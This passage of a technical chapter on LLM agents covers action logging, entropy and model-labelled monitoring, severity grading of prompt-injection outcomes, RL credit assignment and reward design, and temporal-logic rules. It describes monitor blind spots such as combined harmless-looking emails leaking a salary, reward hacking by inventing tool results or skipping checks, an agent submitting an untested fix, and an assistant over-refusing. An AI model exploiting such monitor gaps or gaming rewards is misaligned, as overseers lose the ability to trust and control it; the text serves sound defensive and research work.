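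The office agent has the same arrangement if its scripts run in a sandbox without network access and `send_email` runs outside it. If a rule checked only the recipient, a script could read the salary file and the agent could then email its contents to the finance team. The `send_deletion_report` function described earlier would block that message but still deliver the report, because the harness checks the file names against its own record of deletions.

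## Recording and monitoring actions

The `send_deletion_report` function works only if the harness keeps an accurate record of the files the agent deleted. A monitor can also use such records to check many past actions for mistakes, changes in behaviour and gaps in the permission rules, which check each action individually just before it runs.

### What to record about one action

A useful record has four parts: the raw text, the action it was mapped to, the state in which the action ran and the effect that followed. For the deletion of `q3-copy.pdf`, it might look like this:

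```json
{
  "text": "q3-copy.pdf duplicates q3.pdf, so I will delete it. [call]",
  "action": {"tool": "delete_file", "path": "reports/q3-copy.pdf"},
  "state": {"q3.pdf": "9f2c", "q3-copy.pdf": "9f2c", "q3-final.pdf": "41ab"},
  "effect": {"removed": ["reports/q3-copy.pdf"]}
}
```

The state lists the checksums in the folder just before the deletion. The table shows why no single part is enough.

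| If the log has only | An investigator can learn | But not |
|---|---|---|
| The raw text | What the model wrote, including any reasons it gave | Whether the harness ran a command, and which one |
| The mapped action | Which function the harness called, with which arguments | Whether the parser misread the text, or whether the file was a duplicate |
| The state | Which files were duplicates | What the agent did |
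| The effect | Which file disappeared | Whether the agent or a colleague removed it |

Raw text takes up the most space and may contain private information. But a builder needs it to find parsing errors or to reclassify old actions after changing the text-to-action mapping.

Reconstructing information missing from a log is difficult. Gupta and colleagues wanted to know the state of a software project after each of an agent's edits, so they wrote a program that repeats the logged edits. The program has to tolerate small differences in spacing because the original editing tools did. It does not run logged scripts, so if an agent changed files through a script, some of the reconstructed states are approximate.

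An error code also doesn't reliably show what an action did. The search program `grep` returns an error code when it finds no match, even though the search worked. When Gupta and colleagues excluded such harmless codes, far fewer failures remained than the harness had counted.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent records. The logging methods it compares usually keep inputs and results, but fewer keep the model's reasoning or the permissions that covered an action. Without a record of the permissions, someone who finds `q3-final.pdf` missing cannot tell whether a rule allowed the deletion or the agent bypassed the rules.

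Most of these methods collect records inside the harness, where it is easy to link an effect to the model's request, but they can miss what happens outside it. AgentSight, one of the exceptions, observes network traffic and the operating system from outside the agent's software. In the earlier office example, this kind of logging could record all 42 of the script's deletions, but not which model request led to them. The builder can connect this log to the harness's records by attaching the same identifier to the tool call and to everything the script does.

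Records from different agents may not be comparable even when they share a format. Two harnesses might both log "delete" even though one erases the file and the other moves it to a recycle bin.

### The same trace with three different entropies

Suppose an office agent has only a shell tool and runs 12 different commands. Six read something, three write files and three delete files. A monitor can measure how varied these actions are by applying the entropy formula from the section on grouping to them instead of to the agent's proposals for one step.

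| What counts as the same action | Group sizes | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool name | 12 | 0 |
| Same type of effect | 6, 3, 3 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 |
| Same exact command | 12 groups of 1 | log₂ 12 = 3.58 |

All three figures are correct, but only the middle one is very informative about the agent's behaviour. Grouping actions by tool name would give an entropy of 0 whatever the agent typed into the shell. When actions are grouped by exact command, the entropy mostly measures the length of the trace, since any 24 different commands would give 4.58 bits.

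*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposes monitoring agents with this kind of measure. Action entropy measures variety in the types of action in a trace, tool entropy in the tools used, and trajectory entropy in whole sequences of steps. For example, an operator might receive an alert when tool entropy suddenly rises on tasks where the agent has always used one search tool. As with an agent's proposals, high entropy does not prove that the agent is confused, and low entropy can mean either focus or rigidity, so Arigbabu treats an alert only as a reason to read the trace.

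In a test on 72 artificial traces, an agent that always took the same two steps had an action entropy of 1 bit, and one that planned before acting had 2.80 bits. This confirms that the measure responds to differences in structure, but not that it can find real problems.

A second test shows how much entropy measurements depend on the action space. Arigbabu built two versions of an agent that plans a course of study, one with LangChain and an OpenAI model, the other with Google's Agent Development Kit and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both versions completed the same three tasks, with an action entropy of 2.32 bits, a tool entropy of 2 bits and a trajectory entropy of 0. The software had converted every run into the same five steps, such as choosing modules and building a weekly schedule. Five different steps that each occur once always give an action entropy of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, so Arigbabu does not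 take the match as evidence that the two versions behaved identically.

Tool entropy can also change when a builder updates the tools, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. If the builder replaced the office agent's shell with separate functions for reading, writing and deleting, the agent's tool entropy would jump from 0 to 1.5 bits for exactly the same work. The operator would then receive an alert caused only by the software change.

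Entropy also doesn't depend on which action is most common. An agent that makes six reads, three writes and three deletions has the same entropy, 1.5 bits, as one that makes six deletions, three reads and three writes. A monitor for the office should track each action type's share as well as entropy, so that if an agent changed from the first mix to the second, the record would show deletions rising from 25 to 50 percent.

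### Labelling logged calls with a model

To count reads, writes and deletions in a shell log, somebody has to classify the commands. Gupta and colleagues had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, do this for about 154,000 runs by 38 models on four programming benchmarks. For each tool call, it fills in eight fields:

- one of twelve activities, such as searching for a file or editing the project's code
- the kind of file involved
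- whether the call only reads, changes project files, changes throwaway files or is destructive
- whether the call tests anything
- the paths of the files
- the phase of the work, such as exploring or verifying
- the labelling model's confidence
- the kind of error, if there was one

The labelling model receives a window of events around the call because a command can be ambiguous by itself. For example, `python check.py` might run a throwaway test that the agent has just written or a script that belongs to the project. The model can return output only through a typed function, with a fixed list of values for every field except the file paths.

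These labels revealed differences that success rates don't show. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved 80.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but Opus mostly ran the project's own tests toward the end of a run, while Gemini relied on throwaway tests for almost the whole run. Counting shell calls would not have distinguished the two models, because both kinds of test run in the shell.

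Gupta and colleagues exclude low-confidence labels from analyses that need precision. This is a weaker check than comparing the model's labels with human labels, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong label.

### Act-ONOMY

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general set of labels called Act-ONOMY, developed from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. Its 10 actions are divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories. The actions are grounding (exchanging information with people, tools or surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory.

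Their software labels passages in both the agent's reasoning and its commands, so one turn can have several labels. One run with 10 turns received 33 labels. In 100 runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent, 29.5 percent of the labels were "executing" and 15.7 percent were "reasoning". For HyperAgent, which also repairs software, the figures were 17.3 and 24.0 percent. These shares partly reflect how much each agent writes, because an agent that explains itself at length appears to do more reasoning.

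Labels for reasoning can reveal a mistake that no single command shows. In one run, SWE-agent noted that it should test its repair, recognised that it couldn't run the necessary server, and submitted the repair anyway. The repair failed. Gao and colleagues then checked 32 other runs and found the same pattern in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the pattern needs further investigation before it can be treated as a warning sign.

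To check the labels, two of the researchers independently classified 20 sentences. Gao and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected from chance. If two people agreed on 18 of 20 sentences and chance alone would produce agreement on 4, κ would be (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.875. The table shows the actual results.

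| Comparison | Actions | Sub-actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| A model and the main researcher | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The agreement is good, but the sample was small and its sentences came from research papers, which are often tidier than agent logs. Gao and colleagues consider the labels suitable for comparing agents by the ten broad actions, but want more validation before anyone uses the finer categories for diagnosis.

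### What counts of tool calls show

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy applied the same approach to agents in real use. Claude labelled each of the roughly one million tool calls in the sample. It judged that 0.8 percent were irreversible, that 73 percent had a human involved in some way, and that 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

The 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper bound because, in manual checks, Claude sometimes saw involvement where there was none but was nearly always right when it found none. For example, an agent that moderates comments receives text written by people, although nobody is supervising the agent.

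For rare categories such as irreversible calls, even a low error rate can make a large share of the labels wrong. The 0.8 percent labelled irreversible is about 8,000 calls. If Claude had wrongly labelled 0.4 percent of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of those 8,000 would be mistakes. Claude could also have missed irreversible calls, because a single call often doesn't show whether a deleted file can be restored.

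Anthropic also could not tell whether an action was real. Some calls appeared to make financial trades or steal access keys, but the trades may have been simulated, and Anthropic believes many of the apparent thefts were security tests.

Such counts are more useful for comparisons, as long as the labelling errors are similar in both groups. Claude found human involvement in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones. People therefore seem to supervise individual steps less closely when the work is harder.

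The choice of what to count can change the conclusion about how closely people supervise an agent. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so at least some of them seem to watch the work and step in when necessary. Someone who counted only approvals might conclude that experienced users had stopped supervising.

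### What counts of tools show

A public list of tools shows what agents could do, even when nobody can see their calls. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into three types.

| Type | What the tools do | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
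| Perception | Read or access data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyse data or concepts | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Change something outside the agent | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads. Fourteen people checked Claude's labels by labelling 100 tools each, and 81 percent of their labels matched Claude's, with a kappa of 0.7. Claude was less reliable at labelling whether a tool was general-purpose, like a web browser, or narrow. Six people agreed with 72 percent of these labels, but kappa was only 0.3. Most tools are narrow, so much of this agreement could be chance.

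Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, which doesn't measure how often agents call each tool. If the office agent's three functions came from one server, one download would count as one use each of `list_files`, `delete_file` and `send_email`, so two-thirds of the uses would be actions. But an agent that lists the folder once, deletes 42 files and sends one email makes 43 of its 44 calls to action tools, and an agent that only answers questions about the folder never calls an action tool.

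Stein points out that this method cannot classify what agents do with general-purpose tools, which grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. A browser counts as an action tool even if the agent only uses it to read the news.

The census works best as an early indicator of new abilities. The number of public servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. On that evidence, a financial regulator could reasonably start asking companies about payments by agents, but it would need transaction records to learn how much money agents move.

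### Grading actions by severity

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades what an agent did after reading an attacker's hidden instructions. The grade depends on whether the effect was reversible, whether it reached anyone else and whether it gave someone new access. Simply counting actions would miss these differences, because a misplaced draft and a leaked salary file each count as one action. The table adds office examples.

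| Level | Effect | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harm | Ignore the attacker's instruction |
| L1 | A control blocked the harmful action | Try to email a stranger and fail |
| L2 | Reversible, affects only the user | Save the attacker's text as a draft |
| L3 | Irreversible, affects only the user | Erase the user's private notes |
| L4 | Reaches another person or shared data | Email the corrected table to a stranger |
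| L5 | Expands someone's access | Give a stranger access to the folder |
| L6 | Several harmful actions of increasing severity | Erase the notes, then email the table |

A program assigns the level from the logged calls and a table of each tool's effects. It counts a call as harmful only if its arguments match the attacker's goal, such as when the recipient is the attacker's address, so it would give L0 to an honest mistake like deleting `q3-final.pdf`. To grade mistakes too, a builder would have to compare each effect with what the user asked for.

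Owiredu-Ashley tested the scale on simulated office tasks from AgentDojo. One defence removed dangerous tools, including the email-sending tool, and reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini from 40 percent to 0. But in one of 55 runs, the agent sent the attacker a calendar invitation. The benchmark recorded no successful attack because it checked only for an email. The severity program recorded L4 because it looked for the attacker's address in calls to every tool that could change something. A monitor should likewise define a leak by who receives the information, not by which tool sends it.

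Three newer models also graded 188 of the runs from a plain description of the calls. They agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), and each matched the program's level in 86 to 97 percent of runs. However, all three gave L4 to every run that the program had graded L6.

This is weak evidence that models cannot recognise escalation. Only three runs had reached L6, and the prompt's request for the "single worst outcome" may have led the models to ignore sequences. The definition of L6 is also unclear. Owiredu-Ashley's example is an agent that sends data to an outsider and then deletes the sent message. In the paper's table, these actions are L4 and L3, so the severity falls from the first action to the second.

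### When each action looks harmless

Grading by the worst action misses harm that arises only from a combination of actions. Suppose the office agent emails a manager the total pay of a five-person team, 310,000 euros. The next day, it sends the same manager the total for four of the five, 250,000 euros. Each email contains only a total, but the manager can subtract one from the other to learn that the fifth person earns 60,000 euros. Both emails would receive L0, so the sequence would too. L6 doesn't cover this case, because it requires at least two actions that are harmful by themselves.

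Labelling each call in isolation, as in Anthropic's study, would miss this too. A labelling model given a window of earlier events could detect the connection, but only if both emails fall within the window. If the agent sent them in separate sessions, the monitor would need a record that spans sessions.

For this kind of harm, the monitor has to evaluate the combined result, such as everything the agent has told one recipient or the total it has spent. In the office, it could group sent messages by recipient and have a model review each group for information the recipient should not have. This requires storing the contents of the emails and controlling who can read the log, since the log now reveals the salary. The builder may know some dangerous combinations in advance and can forbid those with rules about the order of actions, which a later section covers.

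## Assigning rewards to actions

A developer can also use records of an agent's actions to train it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write the text that led to high scores. The office agent might receive a reward of 1 if it sends the finance team a correct summary and deletes only the duplicate from the folder, and 0 otherwise. The agent receives this reward only after the last step. Working out how much each decision contributed to the reward is called credit assignment.

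### Treating tokens or turns as actions

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, describes two formulations. In the token-level formulation, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. In the turn-level formulation, the action is the model's complete response, and the next state also depends on the environment, for example on whether the file server accepts a deletion.

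Both formulations measure credit with the advantage

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the reward the agent can expect in state s before it chooses, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect after choosing action a. Suppose a partly trained office agent that has just listed the folder goes on to succeed 60 percent of the time, so V is 0.6. If deleting `q3-copy.pdf` raises the chance of success to 90 percent, that action has an advantage of 0.3. At the turn level, the whole response receives this 0.3, including any reasoning in it. At the token level, the opening of the call, `delete_file("q3-`, is the same whether the agent goes on to delete the duplicate or the corrected table. Most of the advantage therefore belongs to the token "copy".

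Nobody observes these advantages directly, because the only reward comes at the end. GRPO, a widely used training method, avoids the problem by having the agent attempt the same task several times. It gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, based on how the attempt's reward compares with the group's average. As Zhang points out, one wrong tool call in the third turn then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In one software-engineering set-up that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A more precise method has to divide that text into units and estimate what each unit contributed.

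Researchers have combined the utterance and token levels since at least 2024. That year, ArCHer, an early method for training agents over several turns, learned the value of whole utterances and used it to guide the choice of tokens.

An action's credit also depends on what it is compared with. Zhang defines credit as the expected difference in reward between the action and a stated alternative, both taken from the same starting state. Deleting `q3-copy.pdf` gets more credit when the alternative is deleting the corrected table than when the alternative is leaving the folder alone.

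Old logs may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the training data come from an employee who asks permission before deleting a file only on days when the manager is in, and every recorded task succeeds. Asking may have prevented failures on those days. It may also be harmful on the other days, when the employee never tried it. The log would look the same whether asking helped or hurt. Recording when the manager was in would not help, because the employee never tried both options on the same kind of day. If the environment allows it, restoring the same state and trying both actions would settle the question.

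### How long actions dominate an update

Suppose two actions in a successful attempt deserve equal credit. One is a call to `delete_file` that takes 10 tokens, and the other is a script that takes 200. If the training software averages over all 210 tokens, the two actions receive

10 / 210 = 4.8 percent and 200 / 210 = 95.2 percent

of the weight in the update. The script counts 20 times as much as the call only because it is longer. If both actions were mistakes, the agent would likewise receive a much stronger signal to avoid the script.

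Suppose an agent takes two actions, a 10-token call and a 200-token script. If the training objective averages over the tokens within each action and then over the actions, each action gets half the weight. Each token of the call then has a weight of 1/20, and each token of the script has a weight of 1/400. How much the model changes also depends on how strongly each token's probability responds to training.

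*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the imbalance between long and short actions in ALFWorld, a simulated household where commands are short. With averaging over tokens, actions of 17 or more tokens had about 1.4 times the weight of actions of six or fewer. The imbalance could be much larger for an agent that writes whole scripts as well as short calls.

### Fixing an action's credit before dividing it

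Ma and colleagues propose a method called FACTOR, published in August 2026, that first decides how much credit an action deserves and then divides that amount among its tokens. The credit for action t is

A_t = r_t + V(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t)

where r_t is any reward received at that step and V(x_t) is the estimated reward still to come just before the action. For the start of the attempt, FACTOR uses a baseline, which in ALFWorld is the average reward of the other attempts at the task. After the last action, V is 0. The table applies this to two attempts by the office agent, with a baseline of 0.5 and made-up estimates for the later steps.

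| Action | Attempt that deletes the duplicate | Attempt that deletes the corrected table |
|---|---|---|
| List the folder | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 |
| Delete a file | 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3 | 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 |
| Send the email | 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| Total | +0.5 | −0.5 |

GRPO would have penalised every action in the failed attempt, including the listing, which was a sensible step. FACTOR assigns most of the penalty to the deletion. Its credits always add up to the final reward minus the baseline, even if the intermediate estimates are wrong, so a correct total doesn't show that each action received the right share. FACTOR's credits had the same sign as those from a separate, more thorough estimate 84 percent of the time.

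The software produces the estimates by restoring up to two intermediate states from each attempt and letting the agent continue four times from each state. FACTOR therefore needs an environment that can save and restore its state, as Jericho does for text adventures. FACTOR used 3.5 times as many environment interactions as SERL, the method it builds on, and took 1.25 times as long.

FACTOR then divides each action's credit among its tokens. A frozen copy of the model recomputes the probability of each token in the action, given the environment's response, such as "You pick up the apple from the shelf". If the credit is positive, tokens that become more probable receive a larger share. Each token receives the action's credit times a multiplier, and the multipliers are never negative and average exactly 1 within each action. For example, multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would turn a credit of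 0.3 into 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45, which still average 0.3. SERL also adjusts token credit in hindsight but doesn't enforce this average, and its average multiplier differed from 1 by more than 10 percent in 28 percent of the actions measured.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed after training, averaged over three training runs. WebShop is the simulated online shop described earlier, and ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science tasks.

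| Method | Averaging | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | By action | 75.4 | 64.3 | 35.5 |
| SERL | By token | 88.5 | 78.6 | 42.3 |
| SERL | By action | 89.8 | 80.0 | 44.7 |
| FACTOR | By token | 90.3 | 80.4 | 45.1 |
| FACTOR | By action | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |

Averaging by action improved both SERL and FACTOR on every benchmark. FACTOR also stayed ahead when SERL trained longer to match FACTOR's computing time. Its lead grew with task length. In ALFWorld, the lead was 0.4 percentage points on tasks of up to five actions and 5.6 points on tasks of 21 or more.

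In a control experiment, Ma and colleagues randomly swapped the credits among the actions of each attempt. Success fell by 4.0 points on ScienceWorld and 1.2 on ALFWorld, but it didn't fall on WebShop, so crediting the right action probably doesn't explain FACTOR's gain there.

The method also depends on where the action begins, because only the executable command receives its own credit. The reasoning before it receives the credit of the whole attempt, averaged over tokens, so long reasoning can still outweigh short reasoning.

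### Adding token credit to turn credit

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate credit at both levels and add the results. A second model, the critic, predicts the future reward before each response and again before each token. For token j in turn k, the credit is

A_{k,j} = A_k^turn + α (A_{k,j}^tok − average of A^tok over the turn)

Subtracting the average means the token part can move credit around within a response but cannot change the response's average. The number α sets how strongly the token part moves credit.

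In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to look at a book under a desk lamp. It walks to the desk, picks up the book and switches on the lamp. These three turns receive credits of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. The table shows how the token part changes the credit for four of the words.

| Word | Turn | Credit for the turn | Token adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "take" | Pick up the book | 2.348 | +0.180 | 2.528 |
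| "from" | Pick up the book | 2.348 | −0.695 | 1.653 |
| "desklamp" | Switch on the lamp | 1.875 | +0.421 | 2.296 |
| "1", the lamp's number | Switch on the lamp | 1.875 | +0.441 | 2.316 |

The adjustments reflect changes in the critic's predictions as the agent writes the response, so the low figure for "from" doesn't mean the word was a mistake. Chen and colleagues caution that the adjustments don't show what would have happened if the agent had written a different token.

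With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, VETTA completed 95.5 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 94.3 percent for the best alternative tested. It completed 76.0 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 75.2 percent, and 52.2 percent of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 50.7 percent. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a smaller model that reads images scored 84.9 percent when it was rewarded only for solving the puzzle, compared with 78.1 percent for turn-level credit alone and 35.4 percent for token-level credit alone. FACTOR's scores can't be compared with these because the two papers used different sets of test tasks.

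On WebShop, a smaller model succeeded in 72.8 percent of tasks with VETTA's formula, but only 55.0 percent when the two credits were added without subtracting the average. A version with only turn-level credit reached 68.0 percent, so combining the levels gained 4.8 points over the best single level.

The small leads are uncertain, because the error bars come from testing one trained model several times and don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. The best α also varied widely, so a builder would have to tune it for each environment. Raising α from 1 to 3 increased the smaller model's success on WebShop from 59.7 to 73.8 percent but reduced it on ALFWorld from 91.9 to 79.8 percent. VETTA also still averages its update over all tokens, so a 200-token response has 20 times the weight of a 10-token response with the same turn credit.

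### Rewards for readable output

Credit assignment depends on the harness finding an action in the text. Early in training, models often leave out a tag, repeat one or mix ordinary sentences into the command. *T2PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a training method for agents that act over several turns, handles this with two validators. The strict one requires exactly one reasoning section followed by exactly one action section, with no characters from unexpected languages. If the output fails, the lenient one tries to extract the command from the first action tag. If this works, the agent can continue the task but loses 0.1 from its final reward. If neither validator finds an action, the software records a placeholder and applies the same penalty.

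This lets the agent learn from the results of badly formatted actions while still giving it a reason to improve the format. The lenient validator should be used only in training, because in a real office the harness would be running commands based on guesses about what the agent meant, a practice warned against in an earlier section.

Wang and colleagues applied the same penalty to all the methods they trained, so their results do not show how much the penalty helped. They did test another way of teaching the format, which was to train the model to imitate its own high-scoring attempts before reinforcement learning. Without this stage, success on WebShop fell from 81.6 to 61.3 percent. Too much imitation weakened the model's reasoning, so they limited this stage to a few passes over the data.

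A penalty of 0.1 sounds small, but GRPO can magnify it. The method usually divides each difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts receive a reward of 1, and the eighth also succeeds but receives 0.9 because of a missing tag. Its advantage is

(0.9 − 0.9875) / 0.0331 = −2.65

If the eighth attempt had instead used perfect tags and deleted the corrected table, its reward would be 0 and its advantage

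(0 − 0.875) / 0.331 = −2.65

In these two groups, the training algorithm penalises a missing tag as much as a lost file. If it subtracted the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the penalty for a lost file would remain ten times as large as the penalty for a missing tag.

### Adding or multiplying the parts of a score

Other methods give partial credit. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on tool-calling tasks generated by another copy of the model. The format reward gives 0.3 if the output has the right tags, 0.3 if the call parses, and 0.4 if the software can convert it to a standard form. A separate accuracy reward compares the call with the expected one, giving 0.2 for the tool's name, up to 0.3 for the argument names, and up to 0.5 for their values.

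Adding these parts can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the expected call is `list_files` with the path `reports`, but the agent attempts to delete the whole folder by calling `delete_file` with the same path. The tool is wrong, but the argument's name and value are both right, so the call scores 0 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 by this formula.

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, a training method for an assistant used by financial advisers, multiplies the parts instead:

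correctness = S_name × S_comp × S_acc

S_name is 0 if the agent invents a tool name and 1 otherwise. S_comp is the share of the required tools that the agent called, and S_acc is the accuracy of the arguments. The attempt to delete the folder would score 0 even if its arguments were accurate, because the agent never called the one tool the task required.

In Liu's test on 500 requests from the assistant's users, the multiplied score led to tool errors in 15 percent of cases and completed tasks in 88 percent. With the added score, there were tool errors in 22 percent of cases and completed tasks in 80 percent. A reward that recorded only success or failure did about as well as the added score, with 21 and 82 percent, so partial credit alone brought no benefit in this test. Nobody else can repeat the comparison because the test set belongs to one company and is unreleased.

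Multiplying has a drawback early in training, because an agent that gets one part wrong in every attempt gets a correctness score of 0 each time and cannot learn which attempt came closest. Liu first trained the model on 4,200 example traces, after which 45 percent of its attempts earned a correctness score above 0. The score also depends on an up-to-date schema. When engineers renamed a field in one of the company's systems, every correctness score was 0 for two days.

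### Exploiting the boundary of an action

A reward can also teach an agent to exploit how the software counts actions. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents to use workplace websites, invalidates an action if the model writes anything after the closing action tag. The rule is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

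The rule would also catch an agent that doesn't wait for results. After requesting `list_files`, the office agent might invent three checksums and delete a file based on them. If the harness ran every call it found and the invented checksums happened to be right, training would reward the agent for inventing them. But a ban on all further text would also stop harmless batches, such as 42 deletions based on checksums the agent has already received. A builder who wants to allow these could penalise only calls that depend on a result the agent has not yet seen.

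Surplus calls needed a separate penalty. Acikgoz and colleagues multiply the accuracy score by

1 / (1 + 0.25 n)

where n is the number of calls beyond those expected. One extra call reduces a perfect score to 0.8, and four reduce it to 0.5. The reduction is the same whether the extra call lists a folder or deletes the corrected table.

Liu also rewards short traces. An agent that takes no more steps than the best known solution earns 1 point for efficiency, and the score falls in proportion to the excess. The best solution to the office task has three calls. Listing the folder again just before the deletion would add a fourth and reduce the score to 0.67, but this second listing would reveal that a colleague had moved `q3.pdf`. In an environment where nobody else changes the files, the agent would learn to skip this check, and it might then skip it in a real office too.

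Penalising the number of calls also gives an agent with `run_code` a reason to use it, because a whole script counts as one call. Training could therefore push the agent towards the tool whose effects are hardest to check in advance. Penalising the number of effects instead would remove this incentive.

The harness can also set where an action begins. T2PO monitors the model's uncertainty during reasoning. When the uncertainty stops changing, the harness ends the reasoning and inserts the tag that opens the action. A builder who does this should exclude the inserted tokens from the update, because the model did not generate them.

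### A well-formed action and a good effect

Zhuang and colleagues give 0.1 for a valid format, and 1 more if the action and its arguments exactly match a reference solution. If only the type of action matches, they add 0.1 instead of 1. They use matching as a practical substitute for checking what the action did. The table shows the total reward for the office agent, assuming it also has a shell tool and the reference solution calls `delete_file` on `q3-copy.pdf`.

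| Action | Reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_file` on `q3-copy.pdf` | 1.1 | The duplicate is gone |
| `delete_file` on `q3-final.pdf` | 0.2 | The corrected table is gone |
| `rm reports/q3-copy.pdf` in the shell | 0.1 | The duplicate is gone |

The agent gets a higher reward for losing the corrected table than for removing the duplicate another way. The first action would also get a reward of 1.1 if a colleague had just moved `q3.pdf` and the agent deleted the only copy left in the folder.

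A reward based on effects avoids both errors. The trainer can compare the files that remain after each attempt with those that should remain. It can also check the attempt against the tools' declared effects, as in EffectWorld, and against rules about the order of actions, which the next section makes precise. Format can still affect the reward slightly. In ALFWorld, Chen and colleagues give 10 points for completing the task and subtract 0.1 for an invalid action, so 100 invalid actions would cancel out one success.

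Some effects are too serious for good formatting to offset. Liu subtracts 10 points when the financial assistant breaks a regulation, for example by guaranteeing a return. An otherwise perfect attempt that breaks a regulation therefore scores −7 instead of 3, which is lower than any compliant attempt.

Effects on readers are harder to score. In one of Liu's examples, an adviser asked whether a client had made any large withdrawals. The assistant gave the amount and added that the client "may be losing confidence in the market". The tool call was correct and the reply passed the automatic compliance check, but nothing in the data supported the remark. To discourage such replies, Liu trained the model on about 2,000 choices that compliance officers had made between pairs of answers. The assistant then refused too often, in 8 percent of cases. Adding about 300 pairs that ranked a helpful answer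 above an overcautious one, and changing a training setting, reduced this to 1.5 percent.

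## Proving properties of an agent's action sequences

Training can make an agent less likely to break a rule, but a proof can show that no possible trace breaks it, as long as the events are precisely defined. One such rule is that the office agent never deletes a file before a listing has shown it to be a duplicate. A rule that checks each call separately can't express this, because `delete_file("q3-copy.pdf")` is the same call whether or not the agent listed the folder first.

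The rule needs two kinds of event. The event dup(p) occurs when `list_files` returns a file p with the same checksum as another file in the folder. The event delete(p) occurs when the harness is about to run `delete_file` on p. If the builder doesn't specify whether moving a file to a recycle bin counts as delete(p), two people could check the same trace and reach opposite verdicts.

### A rule in temporal logic

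Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for claims about the order of events. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time:

- G φ means that φ holds at every step of the trace.
- F φ means that φ holds at this step or a later one.
- O φ means that φ held at this step or an earlier one (O stands for "once").

In this notation, the office rule is

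G ∀p (delete(p) → O dup(p))

At every step and for every file p, if the agent deletes p, a listing has already shown p to be a duplicate. Basic LTL has no variables such as p, but first-order LTL adds them. The table shows two short traces to check by hand.

| Step | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dup(`q3.pdf`), dup(`q3-copy.pdf`) | dup(`q3.pdf`), dup(`q3-copy.pdf`) |
| 2 | delete(`q3-copy.pdf`) | delete(`q3-final.pdf`) |
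| 3 | Email to the finance team | Email to the finance team |

Neither trace contains a deletion at step 1 or step 3, so the rule holds there automatically. At step 2 of trace A, the agent deletes `q3-copy.pdf`, and dup(`q3-copy.pdf`) occurred at step 1, so trace A passes. At step 2 of trace B, the agent deletes `q3-final.pdf`, but dup(`q3-final.pdf`) never occurred. One failure makes the whole formula false, so trace B fails whatever the agent does later. A monitor can therefore block the deletion at step 2.

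The formula has a gap, though. The listing shows `q3.pdf` and `q3-copy.pdf` to be duplicates of each other, so an agent that deletes both also passes. A stricter version is

G ∀p (delete(p) → ∃q (¬delete(q) S dup(p, q)))

where dup(p, q) means that a listing showed p and a different file q with the same checksum. A S B means that B occurred at some point and A has held at every step since. The agent can now delete `q3-copy.pdf`, but it can't delete `q3.pdf` afterwards, because the only matching file is gone. This version still misses a colleague who moves `q3.pdf`, unless the trace records what colleagues do.

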